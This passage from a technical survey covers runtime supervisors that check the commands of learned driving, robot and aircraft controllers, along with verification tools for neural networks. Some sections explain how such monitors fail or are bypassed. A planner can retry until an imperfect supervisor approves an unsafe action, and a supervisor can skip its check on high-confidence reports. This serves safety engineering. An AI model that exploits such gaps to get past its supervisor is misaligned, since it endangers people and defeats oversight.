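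This is good evidence that the algorithm works in clear weather, but it can't establish a very low failure rate. Even if all 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 2,500. Many of the cases are the same vehicle in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that. The team also judged its own doubtful cases. The proof matters more than the test because it covers every obstacle that meets its conditions.

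*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the bound to an air taxi. The adapted bound guarantees detection of an obstacle when two neighbouring lidar points return from it, provided it is within range and too large to fit between the beams.

Perception Simplex is easier to add to an existing car than certified control, because the main system doesn't have to produce certificates. But it is more vulnerable to snow, because nothing filters out the snowflakes. Its guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary. The guarantee still holds if an obstacle moves away from the car, but not if a pedestrian steps into the car's path.

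### Synergistic Simplex: using some of the main system's outputs

Perception Simplex can brake for an object in the next lane because its detector has no information about lanes. The main system usually has this information, but safety standards discourage supervisors from relying on unverified outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when a supervisor can use such outputs anyway.

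The rule depends on how each output relates to the function that the supervisor protects, which here is obstacle detection:

- **Upstream functions** feed into obstacle detection. An example is software that prepares sensor data for the main detector. The supervisor must not use them, because one fault could then defeat both detectors.
- **Independent functions** neither feed into obstacle detection nor depend on it. Lane detection is the paper's example, and the supervisor may use it.
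- **Downstream functions**, such as the planner, depend on obstacle detection. Using them would create a loop that the analysis can't handle, so the team excludes them for now.

With lane information, the supervisor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. The team proves that the car stays protected if obstacle detection fails, as long as lane detection works. Perception Simplex gives the same guarantee.

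The two designs differ when both functions fail. Suppose obstacle detection misses a pedestrian and lane detection wrongly places the car's lane to her left. Perception Simplex brakes anyway, but Synergistic Simplex may only release the throttle. The team's formulas show the cost. As an illustration, suppose a lane-detection fault alone leads to a dangerous action 50% of the time, and an unprotected obstacle-detection fault does so 80% of the time. Suppose also that a lane-detection fault misleads the supervisor 50% of the time. If both functions fail, the probability of a dangerous action is:

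- 0.5 with Perception Simplex
- 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7 with Synergistic Simplex
- 0.5 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9 with no supervisor.

Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which anyone designing this kind of supervisor assumes will work. The comparison makes lane detection seem more reliable than it is, since engineers can test brakes much more thoroughly than a neural network.

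Their definition of independence also has a gap. It only rules out one function feeding into the other, so two functions can count as independent even if they share a camera or the early layers of a network. In the team's test, a single end-to-end network produced both the lane estimates and the object detections, so a fault in a shared part could corrupt both. The proof holds if lane detection works, but that assumption is least safe when obstacle detection has failed because of such a fault.

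The team tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, running each system ten times in each scenario. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the main system's actions on an empty road and replaying them with a stationary obstacle present.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Main system alone | Collided in every run | Completed 10 of 10 runs, averaging 10.5 s |
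| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 1 of 10 runs, in 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 7 of 10 runs, averaging 15.1 s |

Lane information therefore prevented most of the needless stops. But the roads had no other traffic, the weather was clear, and the team assumed that lane detection was correct. They didn't test the case in which Synergistic Simplex is riskier than its predecessor.

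Before overriding the main system, the supervisor can also report the missed obstacle and request a new plan. It checks the new plan too, and brakes if that plan is still unsafe. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the car only carries out actions that pass the check or come from the fallback. The network in the CARLA tests couldn't accept such reports, so the team tested them in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) with a missed obstacle in its lane. In the other runs, the planner presumably didn't change lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

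### When two situations look the same

All three designs try to make better use of the sensor data, but the data itself limits them. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) expresses this limit as an inequality. The paper is an unreviewed draft (version 0.5), but the proof of the inequality is a few lines long and easy to check.

Suppose a paper bag is lying in the lane in one situation, and a rock of the same size in the other. Driving on is safe with the bag and unsafe with the rock. Three quantities matter:

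- *ᾱ* is the highest acceptable probability that the supervisor permits an unsafe action when the rock is there.
- *β* is the highest acceptable probability that it refuses to let the car drive on when only the bag is there.
- *δ* measures how different the two situations look to the supervisor. It is 0 if they produce the same readings equally often, and 1 if the readings always tell them apart.

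Whatever method the supervisor uses,

*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

When the object is a rock, the supervisor lets the car drive on with probability at most *ᾱ*. The readings for the bag differ from those for the rock by at most *δ*, so the supervisor lets the car drive on for the bag with probability at most *ᾱ* + *δ*. That probability must also be at least 1 − *β*, so 1 − *β* can't exceed *ᾱ* + *δ*.

Suppose *δ* is 0.3 and engineers allow the supervisor to approve driving into the rock at most 1% of the time. The supervisor must then stop for the harmless bag at least 69% of the time. Both error rates can be kept to 1% only if *δ* is at least 0.98, which means the sensors distinguish the rock from the bag almost perfectly.

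This gives a stronger reason not to rely on the main system's object list. If perception misses a pedestrian, the list can be identical to the one for an empty road. In that case *δ* = 0, and a supervisor that reads only the list and lets the car drive on an empty road 99% of the time will also let it drive into the pedestrian 99% of the time. The raw lidar data may still differ clearly between the two cases, and both certified control and Perception Simplex use that data. But if the raw data is identical too, better software can't help, and the car needs another sensor.

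The bound doesn't make safe driving impossible under uncertainty. Wan and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by fencing off a track. The supervisor can also permit only actions that are safe in both situations. (The draft separately analyses what happens when a main system keeps proposing new actions after a rejection, which matters for supervisors that every command has to wait for.)

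Slowing down or waiting for better data is often safe in both cases. If the car first detects the object from 40 m away at 15 m/s, it can keep that speed until it is 26.25 m away, which is its stopping distance with a 0.5 s delay. At that point, about 2.3 times as many lidar beams hit the object as at 40 m, which may be enough to tell a bag from a rock. If it isn't, the supervisor has to brake even if the object is a bag.

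## Must every command wait for the supervisor?

Checking a command takes time, and the car keeps moving during the check. The safety guarantee requires that no command reach the actuators without the supervisor's permission, but the supervisor can sometimes give permission in advance, so not every command has to wait for a check. Similarly, a train may not pass a red signal, but it doesn't have to slow down if the signaller has already cleared the line.

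Wan and colleagues call the permission requirement the no-bypass rule. The machine carries out a proposed action only if the action belongs to a set the supervisor has certified. Otherwise the fallback acts. The main system has no other connection to the actuators. Suppose a fault gives the main system direct access to the motor and brakes 1% of the time. The probability of an unsafe action is then at least 1% of the rate at which the main system proposes unsafe actions. Nobody has put a limit on that rate, and a better supervisor can't reduce it.

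A bypass can be in the supervisor's logic as well as in the wiring. Wan and colleagues give the example of a supervisor that skips its check when the main system reports high confidence. Such a supervisor would never check a faulty network that always reports high confidence.

### How much time is there?

Suppose the car in the running example is travelling at 15 m/s when a pedestrian becomes visible 25 m ahead. With the assured braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 18.75 m to stop. That leaves 6.25 m, or 0.42 s, for all delays between the pedestrian's appearance and full braking. A serial check must finish before the actuators can carry out the command, so a 50 ms check uses 12% of this time.

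The other stages take time too. The table uses the processing times from the earlier pipeline example and adds a lidar that scans ten times a second.

| Delay | Time | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next lidar scan | up to 100 ms | 1.5 m |
| Perception | 100 ms | 1.5 m |
| Planning | 100 ms | 1.5 m |
| Control | 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| Serial check | 50 ms | 0.75 m |
| Left for the brakes to take effect | 47 ms | 0.7 m |

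If the brakes take 150 ms to respond, the car hits the pedestrian at 4.3 m/s (16 km/h). Without the check it would still hit her, at 3.1 m/s (11 km/h), because it is going too fast to stop in time given its other delays. To stop within 25 m, it can travel at up to 14.5 m/s with the check and 14.7 m/s without it, so the check lowers the maximum speed by less than 1 km/h.

That is a small loss if the check always takes 50 ms. But if it occasionally takes 550 ms and the brakes have to wait for it, engineers have to plan for the slow case, and the speed limit falls to 12.2 m/s (44 km/h).

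A serial check delays each command (latency) but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of commands per second (throughput). If the main system sends a command every 100 ms and each check takes 50 ms, every command arrives 50 ms late, but the actuators still receive ten per second. If each check takes 150 ms, a supervisor that checks every command in order can't keep up, and the twentieth command arrives more than a second late. Sharing the checks between two processors would restore the rate, but each command would still arrive 150 ms late.

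### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Must a new command wait for its check? | What happens if the check is late? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial check | Yes | A timer must start the fallback |
| Parallel fallback with a switch | Depends on the switch's default | The fallback's command is ready to use |
| Black-Box Simplex | Yes, but the actuators always have a verified command | The machine follows the last verified sequence |
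| Observer without a veto | No | The main system's command acts, safe or not |

A serial check is the easiest to reason about because no command reaches the actuators unchecked. But blocking a new command doesn't stop the car. If the check hangs, the actuators may keep following the previous command, which could be to accelerate, so the supervisor also needs a timer.

With a parallel fallback, the main system and the fallback both compute a command in every cycle, and a switch just before the actuators selects one. This avoids the delay of starting the fallback after a rejection. The switch can hold the main system's command until the check passes, which makes the check serial, or it can let the command through immediately and change to the fallback if the check fails.

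Letting commands act before they are checked can be safe if the supervisor leaves enough room for the worst command. Suppose the check takes 50 ms and the car is travelling at 15 m/s and can't accelerate faster than 2 m/s². During the check, a faulty main system could take the car 0.75 m closer to the pedestrian and raise its speed to 15.1 m/s, from which it needs 19 m to stop. The supervisor therefore has to keep the gap at 19.75 m or more whenever a new command arrives, instead of 18.75 m. The extra metre is close to the 0.75 m that a serial check adds to the stopping distance, so neither arrangement has a large advantage in this example. Steering needs its own margin, because a wrong steering command can take the car towards someone beside its path.

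An observer adds no delay to commands, but it also provides no guarantee. If a driver takes 1 s to react to a warning, the car travels 15 m, more than twice the 6.25 m available. *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving*, by Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues, describes how Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, connects an observer to something that can act. Apollo's monitor checks the software modules, the data and the computer's health, and reports failures to a separate module called the guardian. The guardian then brakes hard if the ultrasonic sensors have failed or detect an obstacle, and otherwise brings the car to a gentle stop. Together, the two modules form a supervisor, but it acts only after a failure appears.

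### Black-Box Simplex: a verified sequence in reserve

Pek and Althoff's supervisor falls back on the last verified trajectory, and Black-Box Simplex, from Mehmood and colleagues, does the same with a stored sequence of commands. A late check therefore doesn't leave the machine without a safe command. The supervisor repeats four steps:

1. The main system proposes its next command.
2. A backup planner, which nobody has to verify, builds a sequence that starts with that command and ends somewhere the machine can stay safe, such as at a standstill.
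3. The supervisor checks the whole sequence. If the sequence passes in time, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the supervisor keeps the stored one.
4. The actuators carry out the first command in the stored sequence, and the supervisor removes it. If only one command is left, the supervisor keeps repeating it.

The safety proof is by induction. A sequence is permanently safe if the machine stays safe while it follows the whole sequence and then repeats the last command forever. The machine must start with such a sequence, for example by starting parked with the brakes on. Suppose the stored sequence is permanently safe at some step. The supervisor replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence, so whichever one it stores is permanently safe. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is still permanently safe from the new position, so the same argument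 applies at every later step.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m from the pedestrian, and commands last 0.1 s. The supervisor verifies a sequence that holds the speed for 0.1 s and then brakes fully, which needs 20.25 m. If the next check is late, the car starts braking and loses 0.6 m/s (about 2 km/h) before another check can return control to the main system. The passengers feel a jerk, but the car could still stop in time. A sequence that holds the speed for 0.3 s before braking would let the car keep its speed through two late checks, but it would need a gap of at least 23.25 m.

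The proof assumes that the supervisor is correct and has an accurate model of the machine. The stored sequence may run without another check, so the first check must also allow for anything that might happen while the machine follows it, including the pedestrian walking towards the car. Predictions become less certain further ahead, so a long sequence is harder to verify than a short one.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. Twelve robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side, and the supervisor rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots reached their targets. The closest pair came within 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7. In a simpler scenario with seven robots, computing where they could go under sensor noise or disturbances took about 1.5 to 2 ms on a laptop, so it would rarely be late for a control step of 300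 ms.

The team also simulated F-16s that relied on neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. With three aircraft, the networks let two of them come within 175 ft of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 ft apart, above the 1,500 ft minimum. It also kept fifteen aircraft apart, but that case is weaker evidence that the checks can finish in time. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen one after another, it could cover only about 7 s of flight in the 2 s between decisions, which may not be long enough to confirm that every pair is flying apart.

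If every check is late, the machine follows its stored sequence to the end and stays there, safe but doing no useful work. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the main system keeps full control if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves at least one safe sequence available, the backup planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the supervisor accepts every safe sequence. Real components will sometimes fail to meet these conditions, causing needless interventions.

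### Separating the main system from the actuators

The no-bypass rule is easy to enforce if the supervisor has its own computer and only that computer is connected to the actuators. On a shared computer, a hypervisor can block the main system's access to the actuators. Designers still need to know how much delay the separation adds.

Belluardo and colleagues built an early prototype in 2021. They moved Apollo's control module, which computes the steering, throttle and brake commands, from Linux to a small real-time operating system that is better at meeting deadlines. The module ran every 10 ms. The Linux side passed on each message as soon as it arrived. If it had also passed on messages only every 10 ms, a message that just missed its slot would have waited another 10 ms.

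Belluardo and colleagues ran the standard and divided versions for 15 minutes each and found very similar delays, which suggests that separation need not add much delay. However, they showed the results only as histograms and did not report a worst case. They ran everything in simulation, and because they left Apollo's guardian switched off and did not build the fallback controller, they did not test a working supervisor.

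*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), by several of the same researchers, went further by dividing one computer into a trusted side, which alone could reach the motors, and an untrusted side, which ran the neural network. One test machine was an inverted pendulum with a 4 ms control cycle. In each cycle, the trusted side read the sensors, sent the pendulum's state to the network, ran its own simple controller, and collected the network's command. A switch then sent one of the two commands to the motor. Every 2 ms, a monitor checked whether the pendulum was still recoverable and whether the network's commands were arriving on time.

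Over 10,000 samples, the full path through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so the slowest sample came within 0.03 ms of the deadline. The supervisor took less than 0.4 microseconds to compute how close the pendulum was to becoming unrecoverable, and at most 3.1 microseconds to run the switching logic. Almost all the delay came from the neural network and the communication with it. At one sample per cycle, 10,000 samples cover only 40 s, so a longer run could well miss the deadline. The monitor would detect the miss and switch to the simple controller.

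This design doesn't guarantee that the pendulum stays recoverable. The monitor checks only the current state, so a bad command could make the pendulum unrecoverable before the next check. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left this out because time and computing power were short, their recovery region was conservative, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

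The other test machine was a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s and a 100 ms cycle. More than 99% of messages made the round trip between the two sides in 10 microseconds or less. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the trusted side ordered a stop within one cycle. In another test, the team imitated an attack by doubling the speeds that the network requested, and the trusted side reduced them near walls. The rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The team notes that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. The test shows that the speed limits worked, but not that the separation would resist an intruder.

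### NVIDIA's parallel stacks

The commercial design used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA resembles a main system with a parallel fallback. NVIDIA, which supplies the driving software, says that an end-to-end AI stack (a complete set of driving software) does the core driving, while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. On its product page, NVIDIA describes the classical, non-AI stack as safety-certified and says the AI stack runs Alpamayo, a model that combines vision, language and driving actions. Soares describes the same parallel arrangement for a future robotaxi in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*.

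The system needs a component that chooses between the stacks. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the system. According to TechDefused, a small news site, the evaluator chooses which stack is active at any moment. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers only to "independent safety checks".

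In these posts and product pages, NVIDIA does not explain:

- whether a command from the AI stack waits for the evaluator or acts first
- how long an evaluation can take
- what makes the evaluator change stacks, and when it changes back
- whether the two stacks use separate sensors
- what the car does if neither stack has an acceptable plan.

The design could therefore be a serial check, a switch that intervenes afterwards, or a mixture. Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. That award is evidence about the whole car, including its emergency braking and crash protection, but it doesn't show how the car chooses between stacks. The CLA's system is also only driver assistance, so a human has to watch the road and can take over. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so the missing details matter more.

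### Robots that plan with language models

A household robot might use a large language model to turn a request such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" into a list of actions. Suppose writing and checking the plan takes 5 s. A car at 15 m/s would travel 75 m in that time, but a robot standing still in a safe place only keeps its owner waiting. The robot can therefore use a slow serial check of the whole plan before it moves.

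*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) combines such a check with faster ones during the task. In the paper's SafeGate system, a language model lists hazards from the task, the surroundings and the person being served. Fixed rules then approve the request, refuse it, or ask the user for missing information. If the rules approve it, the software takes safety conditions for those hazards from a human-written library, then checks the plan step by step for any action that would break them. The planner can repair a plan that fails and resubmit it, up to a set number of times.

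Once the robot is moving, a monitor checks the conditions before and after each action. If a condition fails, the monitor halts the robot and rejects all further actions, so the planner can't override the halt.

The group tested the approval stage on 230 tasks. SafeGate approved none of the 100 unsafe tasks and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Two existing systems based on fixed constraints approved 26 and 39 of the unsafe tasks. The other 47 tasks were ambiguous and called for a request for more information, which SafeGate made on only 28% of them. GPT-4o without the extra stages asked for it on 91% of the ambiguous tasks, but also on 48% of the safe ones. SafeGate therefore interrupted users much less often, partly because it missed many cases in which it should have asked.

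Obi and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the initial hazard library, so SafeGate may do worse on requests they didn't anticipate. They describe their real-robot tests of the later stages only in general terms and give no run times.

The checks before and after each action also leave a gap. If the robot takes 10 s to carry the coffee across a room and the plan treats this as one action, a child could run into its path after 2 s and the monitor wouldn't check again for another 8 s. The robot still needs a faster supervisor for its movements. The approval stage depends on a language model to identify the hazards. If the model misses one, nothing prompts the software to add the conditions that would prevent it.

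### Trying again after a rejection

Letting a planner try again seems harmless, but it can defeat a supervisor that sometimes makes mistakes. Wan and colleagues consider a supervisor that wrongly approves an unsafe action 5% of the time. Suppose every action that the main system proposes is unsafe, and it keeps proposing new ones until the supervisor approves one. If the supervisor's errors are independent, the probability that an unsafe action gets through within *k* tries is

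1 − (1 − 0.05)*ᵏ*

The chance that at least one attempt gets past the supervisor is 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty. The main system can get past the supervisor just by retrying, without any attempt to deceive it.

The increase depends on how the errors are related. The probability is 50% if at most one of the ten tests can fail at a time, but stays at 5% if the tests always fail together. For example, a supervisor that misjudges the distance to a pedestrian may be wrong about every similar plan, so further tries add little risk. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related can limit the number of tries and make each test stricter. With ten tries and a 0.5% error rate per test, the total probability of an error can't exceed 5%.

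Wan and colleagues propose that the supervisor should certify a whole set of actions instead of testing them one at a time. The 5% limit then has to apply to the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The main system can try as often as it likes, because it can only choose from the set. The group proves that limiting this probability is both necessary and sufficient for the limit on unsafe approvals to hold for every possible main system. It is necessary because if the set contains even one unsafe action, some main system will choose it.

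Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the supervisor checks every 0.1 s, and the sensors place the pedestrian between 20 and 21 m ahead. At 21 m, the car could safely accelerate at up to 2.9 m/s² until the next check. At 20 m, it would have to brake at about 1 m/s² or harder. Because either distance could be correct, the supervisor certifies only the commands that are safe at both, which means braking at about 1 m/s² or harder.

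If the supervisor calculates this set by a procedure with no randomness, the calculation adds no statistical risk. The remaining statistical risk is that the pedestrian is outside the estimated range. That estimate has to be right throughout the journey. At ten checks a second, a range that is wrong once in a million checks would be wrong about once every 28 hours.

Certifying a set of permitted commands, which barrier-function filters also define, can shorten the wait. The supervisor can work out the limit while the main system is still planning, and then only has to compare the command with it. If the calculation takes 50 ms, the supervisor has to allow for how far the car and the pedestrian could move in that time. The set is easy to describe for acceleration, where it is a single limit, but much harder for safe 5 s trajectories. The proof also covers only one gate between the main system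 and the actuators, so a car that checks steering and braking through separate gates would need a new analysis.

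## How does the span between inputs and outputs limit what can be proved?

A supervisor can use a car's speed and its possible distances to a pedestrian to calculate which commands are safe, and engineers can prove that calculation correct with a page of algebra. That claim has a short span because it starts from distance and speed. A claim that starts from camera or lidar data has a long span and is much harder to prove, because engineers must also show that the distances are right, which involves the sensor, the software that reads it, and every street the car might use.

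### Why pixels are harder than distances

Here are two claims about the car in the running example, with its assured braking of 6 m/s²:

- **Short span:** if the gap is at least 18.75 m and the speed is at most 15 m/s, full braking stops the car in time.
- **Long span:** if the camera image shows a pedestrian in the lane, the car brakes in time.

The first problem with a claim that runs from pixels to the system's output is that nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they change over time, so something has to translate the pixels into those terms first. A set of labelled photographs doesn't solve this, because it gives examples of pedestrians and not a definition that covers pedestrians outside the set.

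Claims also get harder to prove as the number of inputs grows. The short claim has two inputs, and dividing each into 100 steps gives 10,000 combinations, which a laptop can check almost instantly. A colour image of only 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 input values. Even if each could only be dark or bright, there would be about 10²⁴⁴² possible images. Proof tools don't try every combination, but they still become less practical with more inputs.

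Finally, the long claim needs a model of the world and the sensor. The short claim only requires knowing how the car moves when it brakes, but for the long one, engineers also have to describe how a street turns into an image, including the light, the rain, the lens and people's clothes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. A range of possible values can cover the uncertainty about braking, but nobody knows the equivalent range for what a pedestrian can look like.

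The short claim avoids all this by assuming its inputs are correct, so it doesn't guarantee the safety of a pedestrian whom the object list places 5 m too far away.

### ACAS Xu: five numbers in, one advisory out

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that issues turn advisories. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its large lookup table. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

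With inputs like these, engineers can write requirements as inequalities. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving such requirements. It works on networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Once the set of positive neurons is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can determine whether any permitted input breaks the requirement. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of positive and zero. Reluplex therefore splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. The name combines ReLU with the simplex algorithm from linear programming, which is unrelated to Sha's Simplex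 architecture.

Newer tools avoid many of these splits by calculating ranges. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*x* − *y*), with *x* between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1. Then 2*x* − *y* is between 1 and 4, so the neuron is always positive and the tool doesn't need to split. If *y* can be as high as 3, the range is −1 to 4, and the tool may have to consider both cases.

These checks have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the requirement held in 139 combinations and found an input that breaks it in the other 47.

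These proofs cover every input in the stated ranges, which testing can't do. But they assume the five numbers are correct, so they can't protect against a sensor that reports the wrong distance. They also cover only single advisories, so a network could satisfy every requirement and still give a sequence of advisories that leads to a collision.

Ruling that out requires a model of how both aircraft move. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind for VerticalCAS, a related system that tells the pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks with three inputs each. The task is to show that the aircraft never come within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally of each other. This claim is closer to what passengers care about, but it needs more assumptions, namely that the other aircraft flies level on a constant course and that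 the pilot responds to each advisory with one of a few accelerations.

### Runway taxiing: a camera instead of numbers

Steering an aircraft along the centreline of a runway is simple given two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The difficult part is estimating them from a camera image. Research on this task is often called TaxiNet, after the neural network that makes the estimates.

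In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues found a way to shorten the list of inputs:

1. They trained a second network, called a generator, to draw the runway image for a given position and heading. Two further inputs vary the appearance of the scene.
2. They joined the generator to the controller. The combined network takes four numbers and produces a steering command, and the pixels are only an intermediate step inside it.
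3. They applied existing verification tools to the combined network and a model of the aircraft's motion.

Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for every image the generator can produce. A real camera can produce images that the generator can't, so they also measured how well the generator covered plausible images. That measurement is a test result, not a proof, so whether the guarantee holds for real camera images still depends on how well the generator represents them.

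Ladner and colleagues include a version of this taxiing task in the competition, and a similar one for cars. In the car task, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 cases, refuted 12 and left one unsettled. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for ACAS Xu, but both tasks have five inputs. This suggests that having few inputs can make even a large network feasible to verify. A refutation is harder to interpret here than for ACAS Xu, because the cause may be a badly drawn image.

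NASA's work on the same problem relies on testing. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied a network that takes images from a wing-mounted camera and passes its estimates to a simple controller. They ran the whole system in the X-Plane flight simulator. Each run down the runway took about three minutes, so one simulator could complete at most 480 runs a day. Because runs were limited, their testing software fitted a statistical model to the results so far and chose new starting conditions near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe.

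In tests, the system worked well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 pm, and it effectively stopped working once the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The designers had trained the network only on images from 9 am. An image generator trained on the same images would probably never have drawn the shadow, so a proof based on it could easily have missed the afternoon failures.

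The tests, by contrast, cover the whole path from image to steering, but only in the conditions that someone thought to simulate, and simulated camera images can differ from real ones.

### What verification tools can settle now

The table shows the 2026 competition results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on five tasks from Ladner and colleagues.

| Task | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
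|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, hard cases | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Results on the photograph tasks somewhat understate the tools' ability, because the people who proposed the tasks left out easy cases or deliberately included hard ones. The tools can still handle networks with thousands of inputs. The winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%) in the main part of the competition.

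The more serious limit is how narrow the requirement is in these cases. Nobody can define the contents of a photograph, so the usual requirement is that a network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular image changes slightly. A proof of this for one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't cover a photograph of a different pedestrian.

The permitted changes are also small. The competition report gives results for one set of networks, trained to make such proofs easier, with changes of up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The standard network classified 57% of the test images correctly, and the tool could prove the answer stable for only 35%. Another task covers changes in the camera's position as small as 0.01 mm, a distance a car at 15 m/s travels in less than a millionth of a second.

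The competition also includes an object detector based on the YOLO design. To make verification feasible, its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used 52 × 52 pixel images, in which a distant pedestrian might be only a few pixels tall.

Verification tools have bugs too, so they belong in the trusted base. The competition's winning tool gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer in the car rounds its numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. If a simple checker could confirm these proofs, nobody would have to trust the code of a tool like Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers wrote over two months with an AI coding assistant.

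### Which method suits which span?

| Method | Typical span | What it needs | What it guarantees | A supervisor it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving with generated monitors (KeYmaera X, ModelPlex) | Measured state to command | Equations of motion and limits on the commands | Safety for every state and setting the model allows, as long as the machine follows the model | A command check that brakes for a measured gap |
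| Reachability | State or trajectory to future positions | Equations of motion, a set of starting states and usually a time limit | No violation within that time from any of those states | A plan check that uses occupancy sets |
| Model checking | Events to operating modes | A model of the modes and the switches between them | Every possible sequence of events in the model obeys the rules | A mission supervisor that selects a safe stop |
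| Neural-network verification | A network's inputs to its outputs | The trained network, with input and output limits as formulas | Every input within the limits gives a permitted output | A supervisor with a small learned fallback that takes a few numbers |
| Temporal-logic monitoring | Recorded signals to a verdict | A rule about order or timing, and signals that show whether it holds | Detection of violations in those signals | A sensor check that tolerates brief camera dropouts |
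| Statistical testing | Any, including pixels to braking | Many representative runs and a way to recognise failures | An upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence | A separate channel with its own obstacle detector |

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for machines that combine software decisions with continuous motion. For the car, it can prove the stopping rule for all speeds and braking values at once, whereas a simulation tests one combination at a time. The proof applies to the real car only if the car behaves like the model. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, turns the verified model into a monitor that checks, during operation, whether the model allows the change between successive measurements.

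Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 40 m from the pedestrian, and starts braking at 6 m/s². After 0.1 s, the model predicts a speed of 14.4 m/s and a gap of 38.53 m. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the speed is still 14.7 m/s, so the monitor can report that the proof no longer applies. (A real monitor has to allow for measurement noise.) But this warning comes only after the car has started to brake. If the gap was 18.75 m when braking began, the warning is too late to prevent a collision.

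Like the perception check that looks for sudden jumps, the monitor misses a constant error. If perception always places the pedestrian 5 m too far away, the gap still shrinks exactly as the model predicts.

Sasaki and colleagues give a typical example of a reachability problem, in which a small neural network controls a car following another. The network has five inputs, including the gap and the car's own speed. Reachability tools have to show that when the lead car slows down, the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 s.

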